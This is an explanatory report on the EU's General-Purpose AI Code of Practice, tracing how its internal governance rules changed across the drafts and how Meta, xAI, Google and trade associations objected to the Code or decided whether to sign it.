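# Why industry groups and AI companies resisted governance rules in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

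## What the AI Act requires and what the Code asked of boards and managers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT are an example. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, and a provider that signs the Code or one of its chapters is a signatory. The Code was published on 10 July 2025, after three public drafts. Trade associations and several providers objected that the drafts were too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, and some of them said the same of the final text. Most of their public objections concerned outside testing, reporting and copyright. Fewer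 concerned the Code's internal governance rules, which set out who inside a company is responsible for the risks of its models.

Two of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, concern every provider, according to the European Commission's guide, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third, Safety and Security, concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. This is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, such as harm to public health or security. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted it said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's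 Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from mid-2025. This chapter contains all the Code's rules on boards, executives and internal audit.

The AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models within the European Commission, selected thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, another risk assessment, and a third, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, technical safeguards. Working Group 4 handled the internal governance rules. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired it, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. The wider process had over 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The drafters received 427 submissions to an opening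 consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They finished the text about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

### What is law and what is voluntary

Article 55 of the EU AI Act puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's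 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the four duties bind providers whether or not they sign. Article 55 lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard that would serve the same purpose. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

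The AI Act leaves many details for a code of practice to fill in. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should meet their obligations and noted that it is unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risk means in practice. *Article 56* directs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice and to aim for codes that cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Under the 2024 wording, codes were also expected to contain key performance indicators, which had to reflect differences in participants' size and capacity. Indicators on boards and executives caused some of the resistance to the Code. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended Article 56, but the drafters worked from the older text.

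None of the four duties mentions a board, an executive or an internal auditor. The Act comes closest in *Recital 114*, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Recital 114 states that providers "should" continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks. It gives risk-management policies as an example of how to do this, and mentions "accountability and governance processes" only as an example of such policies.

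The legal case for the internal governance rules therefore rests on the second duty in Article 55, to assess and mitigate risks. A company can hardly do this if nobody in it is responsible for those risks, and Recital 114 indicates that the legislators had internal governance arrangements in mind. The text gives much weaker support to any particular arrangement, since neither the article nor the recital mentions a risk committee or a chief risk officer. All three drafts cited Article 55(1) as the basis for these rules, and the first and third also cited Recital 114.

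### Three drafts

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that November, covered the duties of boards and executives in about a hundred words. Measure 15 committed signatories to "adequate ownership" of systemic risk at all levels of the organisation, "including at the executive and board levels". It required them to allocate responsibility and resources to executives for addressing the risks, and to the board or its equivalent for overseeing them. It mentioned a risk committee only as an example. A neighbouring measure required companies to assess their risk policy every year and present the assessment to the board. The drafters described the whole text as high-level and left open whether the rules should vary with the size of the provider and whether they should include more examples of adherence.

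The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, was far more specific than the first. Instead of the board, it referred to the "management body", meaning the people who direct a company and oversee its managers. Commitment 14 obliged signatories to allocate responsibility and resources within this body, "both in its management and supervisory functions", and in product and development teams. Signatories also had to make clear which staff ran the business activities that might create systemic risk, which staff oversaw and supported the handling of that risk, and which staff gave independent assurance that it was handled adequately. The draft encouraged but did not require a healthy risk culture.

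The commitment came with a list of "potential" key performance indicators. For companies larger than a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), one indicator was that the signatory had appointed a Chief Risk Officer or equivalent, with a well-staffed risk function. Another was that part of the supervisory body was responsible for overseeing systemic risk, "for example by establishing an audit or risk committee", supported by an internal audit function that "reports directly to them". Both drew on the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. In that model, operating managers are responsible for the risks they create, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal audit gives the board an independent view of both.

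The chairs called the indicators preliminary examples, but a company lawyer could still have read them as tests. The committee was only one way to meet an indicator, but having a Chief Risk Officer or equivalent was itself an indicator. Another indicator depended on a formal assessment concluding that the company had allocated responsibility and resources properly.

The drafters explained in a note beneath the text that they had taken "management body" from established usage, citing Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They had merged the earlier measures to suit companies without a distinct board and executive, and added the indicators because stakeholders had suggested robust oversight measures, including internal audit. The extra detail, which others would soon call prescriptive, therefore came partly from the consultation.

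In March 2025 the third draft dropped key performance indicators from the entire Code. On the governance commitment, the drafters wrote in the text that the European Commission published that some stakeholders had found the earlier version too prescriptive, partly because they had taken the indicators as compulsory, which "was not our intention in drafting". Stakeholders had also commonly asked which existing standards would count as proof of compliance. Commitment II.10 therefore stated a general duty and then described ways of meeting it. Signatories "shall clearly define responsibilities" of four kinds:

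- overseeing the company's work on systemic risk;
- managing the risks themselves;
- supporting and monitoring that work;
- giving the supervisory body assurance that the work is adequate.

They had to spread these over the levels of the organisation, from the supervisory body down to operational teams, as appropriate for its structure.

A signatory could then gain a presumption of compliance in either of two ways. It could follow any one of four published references: two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), part of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Three Lines Model. Or it could adopt a full list of roles, including a specific committee of the supervisory body, a risk officer with no responsibility for research or products, and an internal audit function organisationally independent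 of management. The list was longer and stricter than the indicators it replaced, but a company that followed one of the four references did not need to adopt it.

Signatories now had to promote a healthy risk culture, which the second draft had only encouraged. A separate commitment, II.13, barred them from retaliating against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks.

### The final text

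Commitment 8 of the final Safety and Security chapter keeps the structure of the third draft. Signatories define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", allocate appropriate resources to the people who hold them, and promote a healthy risk culture. The same four kinds of responsibility are mandatory, but signatories assign them "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure and organisational complexity", and the levels include internal and external auditors only "if available".

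The larger change is that the commitment no longer includes the ISO and NIST documents or the Three Lines Model. A recital at the head of the chapter states only that signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that those cover the chapter's provisions. The list of roles is therefore the only stated route by which the measure on responsibilities "is presumed to be fulfilled". The drafters also loosened that list. An independent council or board may now provide oversight in place of a committee of the management body, and an "equivalent" may replace the internal audit function. The text no longer requires internal audit to be organisationally independent of management or to follow industry best practice. A company that already worked to the NIST framework would have found the third draft easier to satisfy, while one with an unusual structure and no such framework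 is better off with the final version.

The ban on retaliation, previously a separate commitment, became the last of seven examples of a healthy risk culture. The EU's whistleblower protection directive applies regardless, but the chairs wrote of "the limitations of current legal protections" and recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI.

The second and third drafts included notes giving reasons, but Commitment 8 has no such note. In their joint statement, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not connect either to the rules on boards.

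### An ordinary board under Commitment 8

Suppose a large provider has ten directors, most of them non-executive, and an audit committee. A head of research and a head of product report to the chief executive, and the safety team reports to the head of research. The chapter's glossary allows the executive and supervisory functions to belong to one management body or to separate parts of it. This company doesn't need to create a new body, because its non-executive directors already supervise and its top managers already run the business.

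If the company signs, it has to decide who holds each of the four responsibilities. It must describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the written policy on systemic risk that every signatory of the chapter adopts. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of confirming it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has released a sample Framework into the public domain with a section on allocating these responsibilities. The board must also monitor whether the people in charge have the staff, money, information and computing power they need. Finally, the company must take steps towards a healthy risk culture, and it can choose among examples such as anonymous staff surveys and internal reporting channels that people use.

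For the presumption it would go further:

- The board gives its audit committee, or a new risk committee, the job of overseeing how the company handles systemic risk.
- The heads of research and product own the risks that arise in their departments and delegate parts of the task to the managers below them.
- Another executive, perhaps called Chief Risk Officer, supports and monitors the risk work, including the risk assessments, and may not also be responsible for research or product.
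- The head of internal audit, or someone comparable, gives the committee assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

Appointing the separate executive would change this company most. Its safety team now conducts risk assessments under the head of research, and responsibility for them would have to move.

Commitment 8 leaves much to the company. The company picks the titles, decides whether an existing committee can take on the work, and brings in outside auditors only "as appropriate". The commitment does not set how many directors must be independent or how often the committee meets, and it gives the committee no veto over a model's release. The company may also depart from the list. For example, keeping oversight with the full board would fit the basic duty, which refers to the management body in its supervisory function, but not the presumption, which calls for a specific committee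 or an independent body. The company would then have to persuade the AI Office that this arrangement met the duty.

The Code asks less of SMEs and small mid-cap companies. One director can take primary responsibility for oversight, and the executive who monitors risk may also run research. Instead of using an internal audit function, the supervisory body can review the arrangements itself from time to time, for instance by approving the company's periodic assessment of its Framework.

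## What trade bodies and companies objected to in the drafts

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, was the most persistent public critic of the drafts. Its European office said in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), a statement issued the day the second draft appeared, that the Code risked becoming "an undemocratic vehicle" that would overturn the legislative process. CCIA also criticised the third draft in March 2025 and the final text in July. Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code of practice* reports that DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, found the third draft somewhat improved but said parts of it still went beyond the Act.

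Fifteen other associations, including Germany's Bitkom, jointly called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. Eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe issued a longer joint statement on 1 April 2025. In May, ten bodies, including CCIA, DOT Europe and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), asked for a simpler and less prescriptive final text in *Putting Simplification into Action*. DigitalEurope, the umbrella group for national technology associations, signed none of these three texts. The federation of German industry (BDI) complained of costly reporting and compliance burdens, especially for industrial users of AI, in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

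Some companies' objections are public because Germany's lobby register publishes papers that lobbyists send to ministries and members of parliament. Google's German subsidiary filed two relevant papers on the second draft, a two-page summary sent to the finance ministry and a seven-page *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* sent to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025). Google filed the position paper, but it presents the joint views of several unnamed providers. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry a two-page paper on the second draft in February and a five-page paper on the third in April, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). One sentence about technical documentation is identical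 in the joint paper and Microsoft's first paper. The two probably share a source, though this doesn't prove that Microsoft endorsed the joint paper.

### Going beyond the Act

The argument about the Code's scope began before the first draft. In *The AIA Code of Practice*, an August 2024 paper for CCIA, Padova and Thess (2024) advised the drafters to stay within the Act, avoid interpreting copyright law and give providers a good reason to sign. Otherwise, they wrote, providers might rely on their own compliance arrangements. After the third draft, CCIA's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, argued in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* that a Code requiring more than the Act does would put signatories at a disadvantage. This is true only if non-signatories face lighter demands. They still have to satisfy the Commission by other means, and in spring 2025 nobody knew how much it would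 ask of them.

CCIA's main example was external assessment, in which people independent of the provider test or review a model's risks. It said the EU's legislators had explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment, but it did not cite the negotiating texts. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not specify who does the testing. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". Microsoft, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, read the recital as leaving the choice to the provider. The drafters cited the same recital to support their view that outside assessment is appropriate in some cases and unnecessary in others. The Act contains no general duty to hire outside assessors, but it leaves open who decides what is appropriate, and the Code was meant to settle such questions.

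The second draft did not require outside assessors in every case before release either. Under Measure 16.1 in the European Commission's text, a signatory needed them for a particular systemic risk if either of two conditions held:

- it could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market;
- it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment required sensitive national security information.

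If a provider then searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report, where it tells the AI Office how it assessed and reduced a model's risks.

The drafters said that providers had worried about the first draft because there were too few qualified assessors, outside assessment might be onerous and unnecessary, and it might turn into a system of prior approval. Other participants had wanted stricter mandatory testing. The drafters answered the first two worries with the conditions and the fallback. On prior approval, they pointed out that the Model Report was due only at release and that a provider could disagree with its assessors, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

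The second draft would have required external assessment if a model might add risk or its developer lacked the expertise to assess it. The providers' joint paper proposed making external assessment optional, and encouraging it only when both conditions held. Under the second draft, a large developer that built a model with new biological capabilities would have needed outside assessors even if it employed its own biosecurity specialists. Under the joint proposal, the company would not even have been encouraged to use outside assessors, because it had the expertise in-house. The companies with the most capable models tend to have the most expertise, so the proposal would have exempted many of the cases for which the drafters wrote the rule.

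CCIA's word "mandatory" is much more accurate for Measure 16.2, which covered the period after release and had no comparable conditions. Signatories had to ensure "sufficient exploratory assessment" by outsiders. Providers of closed models also had to give independent researchers secure and "non-restrictive" access and protect them from legal action if they followed the rules. One indicator set a 30-day limit for granting access after a formal request. The drafters noted that few respondents had objected to this measure in the first draft. Objections came once the details were written out, and the joint paper called the access requirements "a red line".

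Copyright was the other large complaint about scope. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* said that the draft made the AI Office a copyright regulator, although only courts may interpret copyright law. It also said that the draft made developers prove their compliance, when normally the person alleging an infringement must prove it. The providers wanted to drop the duty to check whether datasets acquired from others complied with the law. Publishers wanted stricter rules. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe told Kroet that it was "just not good enough" to ask AI companies for best efforts not to use content without authorisation.

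Companies also objected to assessing risks that depend on the product built around a model. Microsoft wanted to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that companies would have to assess, arguing that manipulative behaviour typically emerges once someone has integrated the model into a system. The Act regulates such systems separately. The joint paper made nearly the same argument against including large-scale discrimination on the list.

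### Fixing methods too early

Companies argued that prescriptive rules, which fix the method a company must use as well as the result it must reach, would freeze practices that were still changing. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft gave the example of an expectation that providers commit a specific percentage of engineering hours, which an indicator set at 75% of the hours of the company's largest non-safety project.

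If that project takes 40 engineers a year at 1,600 hours each, it uses 64,000 hours. The company would then need 48,000 hours, the work of 30 engineers, to meet the indicator. If it builds a tool that automates half of its adversarial testing, it might do the same work in 24,000 hours and fall 24,000 hours short. If it doubles the commercial project instead, the target rises to 96,000 hours even though the risk may not have changed. Microsoft made the first point in general terms, arguing that the rule would discourage companies from developing automation for tasks such as adversarial testing.

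The chairs dropped the indicators from the third draft and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, though some companies also complained about reporting. Some prescriptive rules remained. Microsoft objected to the draft's proposed qualifications, such as a PhD, for staff who evaluate models. It argued that no standard showed that these credentials measure competence well, and that in a large company researchers may devise a test while security engineers run it. On its blog, CCIA made the same complaint about rules on how to set up evaluation teams.

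The drafters explained in the second draft that they were specific so that providers would have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". They also wrote that the Code should recognise less burdensome methods where a provider could show equal or better safety. A rule based only on results also needs an agreed way to measure them, and Microsoft described the science and standards of AI evaluation as "nascent" when it argued against compulsory outside testing. For now, a regulator can check staffing and effort more easily than safety. This is a reason to ask about resources, though it hardly justifies a figure of 75%.

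### Repeated reviews

Commitment 15 of the second draft introduced two reviews. An adherence assessment, six months after a model's release, covered whether the company had followed its Safety and Security Framework. An adequacy assessment covered whether the Framework was good enough, including for models planned over the next nine months. The adequacy assessment was due every six months, or within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that a model met the criteria for systemic risk, whichever came sooner.

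Microsoft said that such a schedule was not based on risk and would divert safety engineers and researchers into redundant paperwork. It proposed updates whenever a model's risk profile changed substantially. Google similarly complained in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that six-monthly reports would keep essential staff from core business. The joint paper asked the drafters to remove the commitment because the Model Report would already document compliance, or else to make the reviews annual. It also opposed repeating model evaluations every six months.

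The third draft required an adequacy assessment for each model, again four weeks after notification. By then the company had to submit forecasts of the model's capabilities and potential systemic risks, along with plans for reducing those risks. Microsoft objected that training would usually still be under way. For example, a company that notifies the AI Office in January of a training run lasting until May would have to report in February, months before it could test the finished model. Microsoft called the likely result "premature, incomplete, and misleading".

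The drafters explained in the second draft that an early adequacy assessment would show a company where its practices were insufficient while it still had time to change them during development. The February report in the example would therefore check the company's preparations, and the missing test results matter less for that purpose. Microsoft's complaint is stronger against the third draft's demand for details about the model, many of which a company would have to revise a few months later.

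### Trade secrets, security and near-misses

The providers wanted to disclose less about how they build models. The joint paper objected to giving exact parameter counts, departures from standard model architecture and information about each stage of training. It proposed broad ranges instead of exact figures. It also warned that revealing the location of data centres or stored model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour) could help attackers. Microsoft asked to report the size of training datasets in ranges.

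Security was also the main argument against giving outside assessors deep access. The second draft provided for "grey-box" and "white-box" access, which lets an assessor examine some or all of a model's internal workings. The joint paper called for limiting assessors to an API, which lets them only send inputs and receive outputs. It also opposed letting them publish results without the provider's agreement. The drafters had already required assessors to have information security suited to their level of access, and published reports could omit sensitive information. These safeguards reduce the risk of a leak, but each additional person with access to a model's internals still adds to that risk.

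The same paper asked for two measures to protect model weights and control access to them to be removed entirely. It called the required controls untested and too prescriptive, and argued that existing law already protects intellectual property. The providers therefore cited security as a reason to oppose outside access while also opposing binding security rules for themselves. These positions are consistent if companies protect their weights better when they choose the methods themselves.

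Microsoft said that the third draft's duty to track and report near-misses, events that almost became serious incidents, went beyond Article 55, which requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents". The text of the article supports this objection. ACT | The App Association, a trade body for app developers, had gone further in its answers to the consultation on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), saying that such reports would "serve no public interest". That claim is much harder to defend, since a near-miss can reveal a fault before it harms anyone.

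### How much of this concerned boards

Few of the objections concerned governance. The Central and Eastern European statement in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* includes "governance" in a list of issues that needed refinement, but none of its eleven headings deals with boards or executives. The ten associations that signed the May statement raised concerns about third parties in risk assessment, notification and reporting, copyright, and unclear effects on companies that build on the models. Microsoft's two short papers and Google's two-page summary do not contest board responsibility. Both companies sent the economy ministry longer documents, including 102 pages from Google on 15 January 2025, the last day for comments on the second draft, but a summary normally contains what its author considers most important.

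Two submissions directly opposed the internal governance rules. The joint paper spent three sentences on them. The providers called Commitment 14 "overly prescriptive and cumbersome", said companies should decide for themselves how to allocate responsibilities, and wrote that the Code should not mandate "reporting lines and corporate audit functions". The complaint had a basis in the draft, because the indicators for larger companies covered both. The paper offered no evidence that such requirements would be costly or would make a model less safe.

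The App Association objected to the first draft's reference to board risk committees. It argued that a committee might not suit every company and would burden small firms in particular. The draft mentioned the committee only as an example. When the drafters asked whether to add more examples, the association replied that these would become "de facto one-size-fits-all steps". That prediction was reasonable, since companies did take the second draft's indicators as compulsory. The argument about small firms was weaker, because the drafters expected few providers to fall under the chapter. The association did not answer the neighbouring question, on the responsibility of executives.

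The association objected more strongly to giving the state access to company decisions. The first draft asked signatories to describe when outsiders would have a say in whether to develop or release a model. The association took this to mean that companies should consult the AI Office, and called that improper. It also said companies should under no circumstances have to give an enforcement authority information about their internal decision-making. The drafters clarified in the second draft that the Code did not require outside involvement or authorisation, and that a company only had to state whether there was any.

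Repeated reviews overlapped with internal governance, because a company's internal audit staff could conduct them and the results went to the board. The joint paper objected that the reviews resembled compliance audits, citing duplication and staff time, but it did not object to the board receiving the results.

### What the final text changed

Companies got much of what they wanted on fixed methods and review schedules. The final Code did not restore the indicators. A signatory must review its Framework at least once a year, the interval the joint paper had requested as a fallback, and more often if it has reason to think the Framework is failing. It must have the Framework in place within four weeks of notification, but no longer has to provide a separate assessment of an unfinished model. Companies must still update the Model Reports for their most capable models every six months, with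 exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

Bitkom (2025) welcomed the safety rules' greater focus on results and said the final text generally relieved providers of responsibility for third-party datasets, as the joint paper had sought. BSA (2025) said the text protected trade secrets better and fit the Act more closely, but it still had concerns about some provisions. Large-scale discrimination was no longer on the list of compulsory risks, which met an industry demand but disappointed civil society groups. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe had told Kroet in March that the third draft left the most serious risks to fundamental rights optional.

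The companies wanted external assessment to be voluntary, but the final chapter requires independent evaluators to assess models before release. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search. The second draft was similar but also made a lack of in-house expertise a separate trigger for external assessment. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, counted the requirement among the Code's strengths in its analysis, *GPAI Code of Practice*, but saw potential loopholes. After release, companies must still give outside evaluators access, although they can set criteria for choosing them.

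Harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list of risks. Bitkom objected that a stricter duty to search for risks without a fixed list would create new legal uncertainty. CCIA acknowledged in *AI Act* (2025) that the safety rules were clearer but still found them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", citing external evaluations as an example. It thought the copyright chapter had become worse, partly because of new rules on handling complaints. The final text also kept the rules on boards and executives, which CCIA, Bitkom and BSA did not mention in their responses to it.

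## How Meta, xAI and Google decided whether to sign

The Commission asked existing providers to sign the final text before 1 August 2025, just before the Act's duties took effect, which gave them about three weeks to decide. But it explained in its answers to providers' questions that a company can sign or withdraw at any time, and can sign only some of the chapters.

### What a signature changes

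The Act applies whether or not a provider signs the Code, so the decision is about how the provider will prove that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to prove compliance. For signatories, the AI Office concentrates on checking whether they follow the Code. It also promised to assume good faith and help companies catch up if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act gives some basis for expecting smaller fines, since Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

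A provider that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code, so a company that rejects the Code may still have to discuss it measure by measure. The Commission also warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

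The AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Before issuing such an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

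Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. Meta's revenue for 2025 was about $201 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach about $6 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to a request for information or for refusing access to a model, but not for declining to sign the code.

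External evaluation shows how signatories could end up worse off than other providers, as CCIA's policy blog had warned. A non-signatory could test its model with its own specialists instead of independent evaluators and argue that Article 55 requires nothing more. If the AI Office agreed, the company would save money and keep outsiders away from its model. Otherwise, it would have to change its practice and might face a fine.

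The suggested gap analysis indicates that the AI Office will not readily accept less from non-signatories than the Code requires. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had a similar impression in December 2026, writing in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

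### Meta

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Kaplan also appealed to the concerns of European companies, whose chief executives had asked for more time to comply with the rules, Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan wrote that Meta shared their worry that "over-reach" would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe and stunt companies that build on them. The EU could satisfy the executives' request by postponing the rules, but that would not address Meta's objection to what the Code contained.

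Kaplan named no chapter or measure to support either reason, so it is unclear from the post whether Meta cared most about copyright, outside evaluators or boards. The only earlier criticism from Meta that Kroet mentions is a general complaint that the Commission's work on these models stifled innovation. Neither Kroet nor Reuters reports that Meta objected to the internal governance rules. Meta could have been one of the unnamed providers behind the joint paper that Google filed, but the paper is not evidence about Meta either way.

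The complaint about legal uncertainty had some basis when Kaplan made it. The member states and the AI Office had not yet approved the Code, and the Commission published guidance on the underlying rules that day. But a company that refuses to sign the Code faces a different uncertainty, because it has to find out for itself what the AI Office will accept. Kaplan's second reason is easier to support. The Code's rules on outside evaluators and on boards go further than the wording of Article 55, though he mentioned neither.

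Meta could also have signed a single chapter, but it declined even the Transparency chapter, which offers providers a standard form for documenting their models. This suggests that Meta objected to the Code as a whole, or to the Act behind it, more than to any one group of rules.

In September 2026, Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories. It has since released two models that raise different questions under the Act. On 12 October it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three days later Meta published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, but kept Muse Wonder closed.

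Publishing the weights can reduce what a provider owes the AI Office. Under Article 53, a model with a genuinely free and open licence is exempt from some of the documentation duties, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, explained. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Meta would then have reached the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion tokens:

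6 × 42 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 10^25

Above that amount, the Act would presume systemic risk and the exemption would not apply. Muse Wonder does not qualify for the exemption while its weights remain closed.

According to Chen, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. Such a framework could form part of the "alternative adequate means" that a non-signatory uses to show compliance. Meta would still have to persuade the AI Office that its own thresholds satisfy the Act.

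### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In its announcement on 31 July 2025, xAI wrote that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the rules were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Shah reports in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* that the company called the copyright provisions a clear "over-reach". xAI also declined to sign the Transparency chapter but did not say what was wrong with it.

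xAI signed only the chapter that contains the internal governance rules. If those rules had been the main obstacle, xAI would have had good reason to sign the other two chapters instead. The chapter it signed also requires outside evaluation, which CCIA complained about most persistently.

xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter is some evidence that it found the copyright commitments harder to accept than the rules on its own management. The Act applies to non-signatories in both areas, so xAI could either sign or prove compliance by itself. It chose to prove compliance by itself on copyright, while signing the safety chapter spared it from designing and defending its own way of meeting Article 55. xAI may still have disliked the governance rules, because it accepted the chapter as a package and may have tolerated some commitments for the sake of the others.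 Other companies may have weighed the chapters differently.

By September 2026 xAI still had not signed the chapters on transparency and copyright. The European Commission states on its list of signatories that xAI must demonstrate compliance in those two areas by other adequate means. xAI can rely on the Code for systemic risk if it does what the chapter on that subject requires, including allocating the four kinds of responsibility for risk.

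In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave signatories more help with that task. It analyses how providers should interpret Commitment 8 and offers a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities. It focuses on this measure because the need for clarification is greatest there. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the governance rules were too prescriptive, since more than a year after the Code was published, the difficulty was at least partly that the measure left companies unsure what to do.

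### Google and the other signatories

Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the whole Code. In its blog post *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than earlier ones had. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote the post, according to Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

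Google still feared that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm the development of AI in Europe. It did not say which approvals it meant. The Code requires no outside authorisation, so Google may have meant delays caused by evaluation and paperwork. Google also cited an estimate that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034, but that figure does not show how much the Code might reduce the gain.

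The post lists Google's remaining concerns but does not mention boards, executives or internal audit. A few months earlier, Google had filed the joint paper that opposed the governance commitment, yet it signed the code even though the final text still contained a version of that commitment. The removal of the indicators may have been enough for Google, or the issue may never have mattered much to the company.

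Microsoft, which had also sent the German government detailed objections, signed all three chapters as well. The two companies with the most detailed criticism on the public record therefore accepted the Code. Meta refused to sign and did not name any measure it objected to.

Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha were among the first 26 signatories, according to Kroet (2025). *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* put the number at 29 in 2026, when the AI Office set up a group to help signatories apply the Code consistently. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, and listed xAI separately. The list gives no reason for the lower number, but the large developers have stayed, so the drop does not indicate that the main companies are turning away from the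 Code.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

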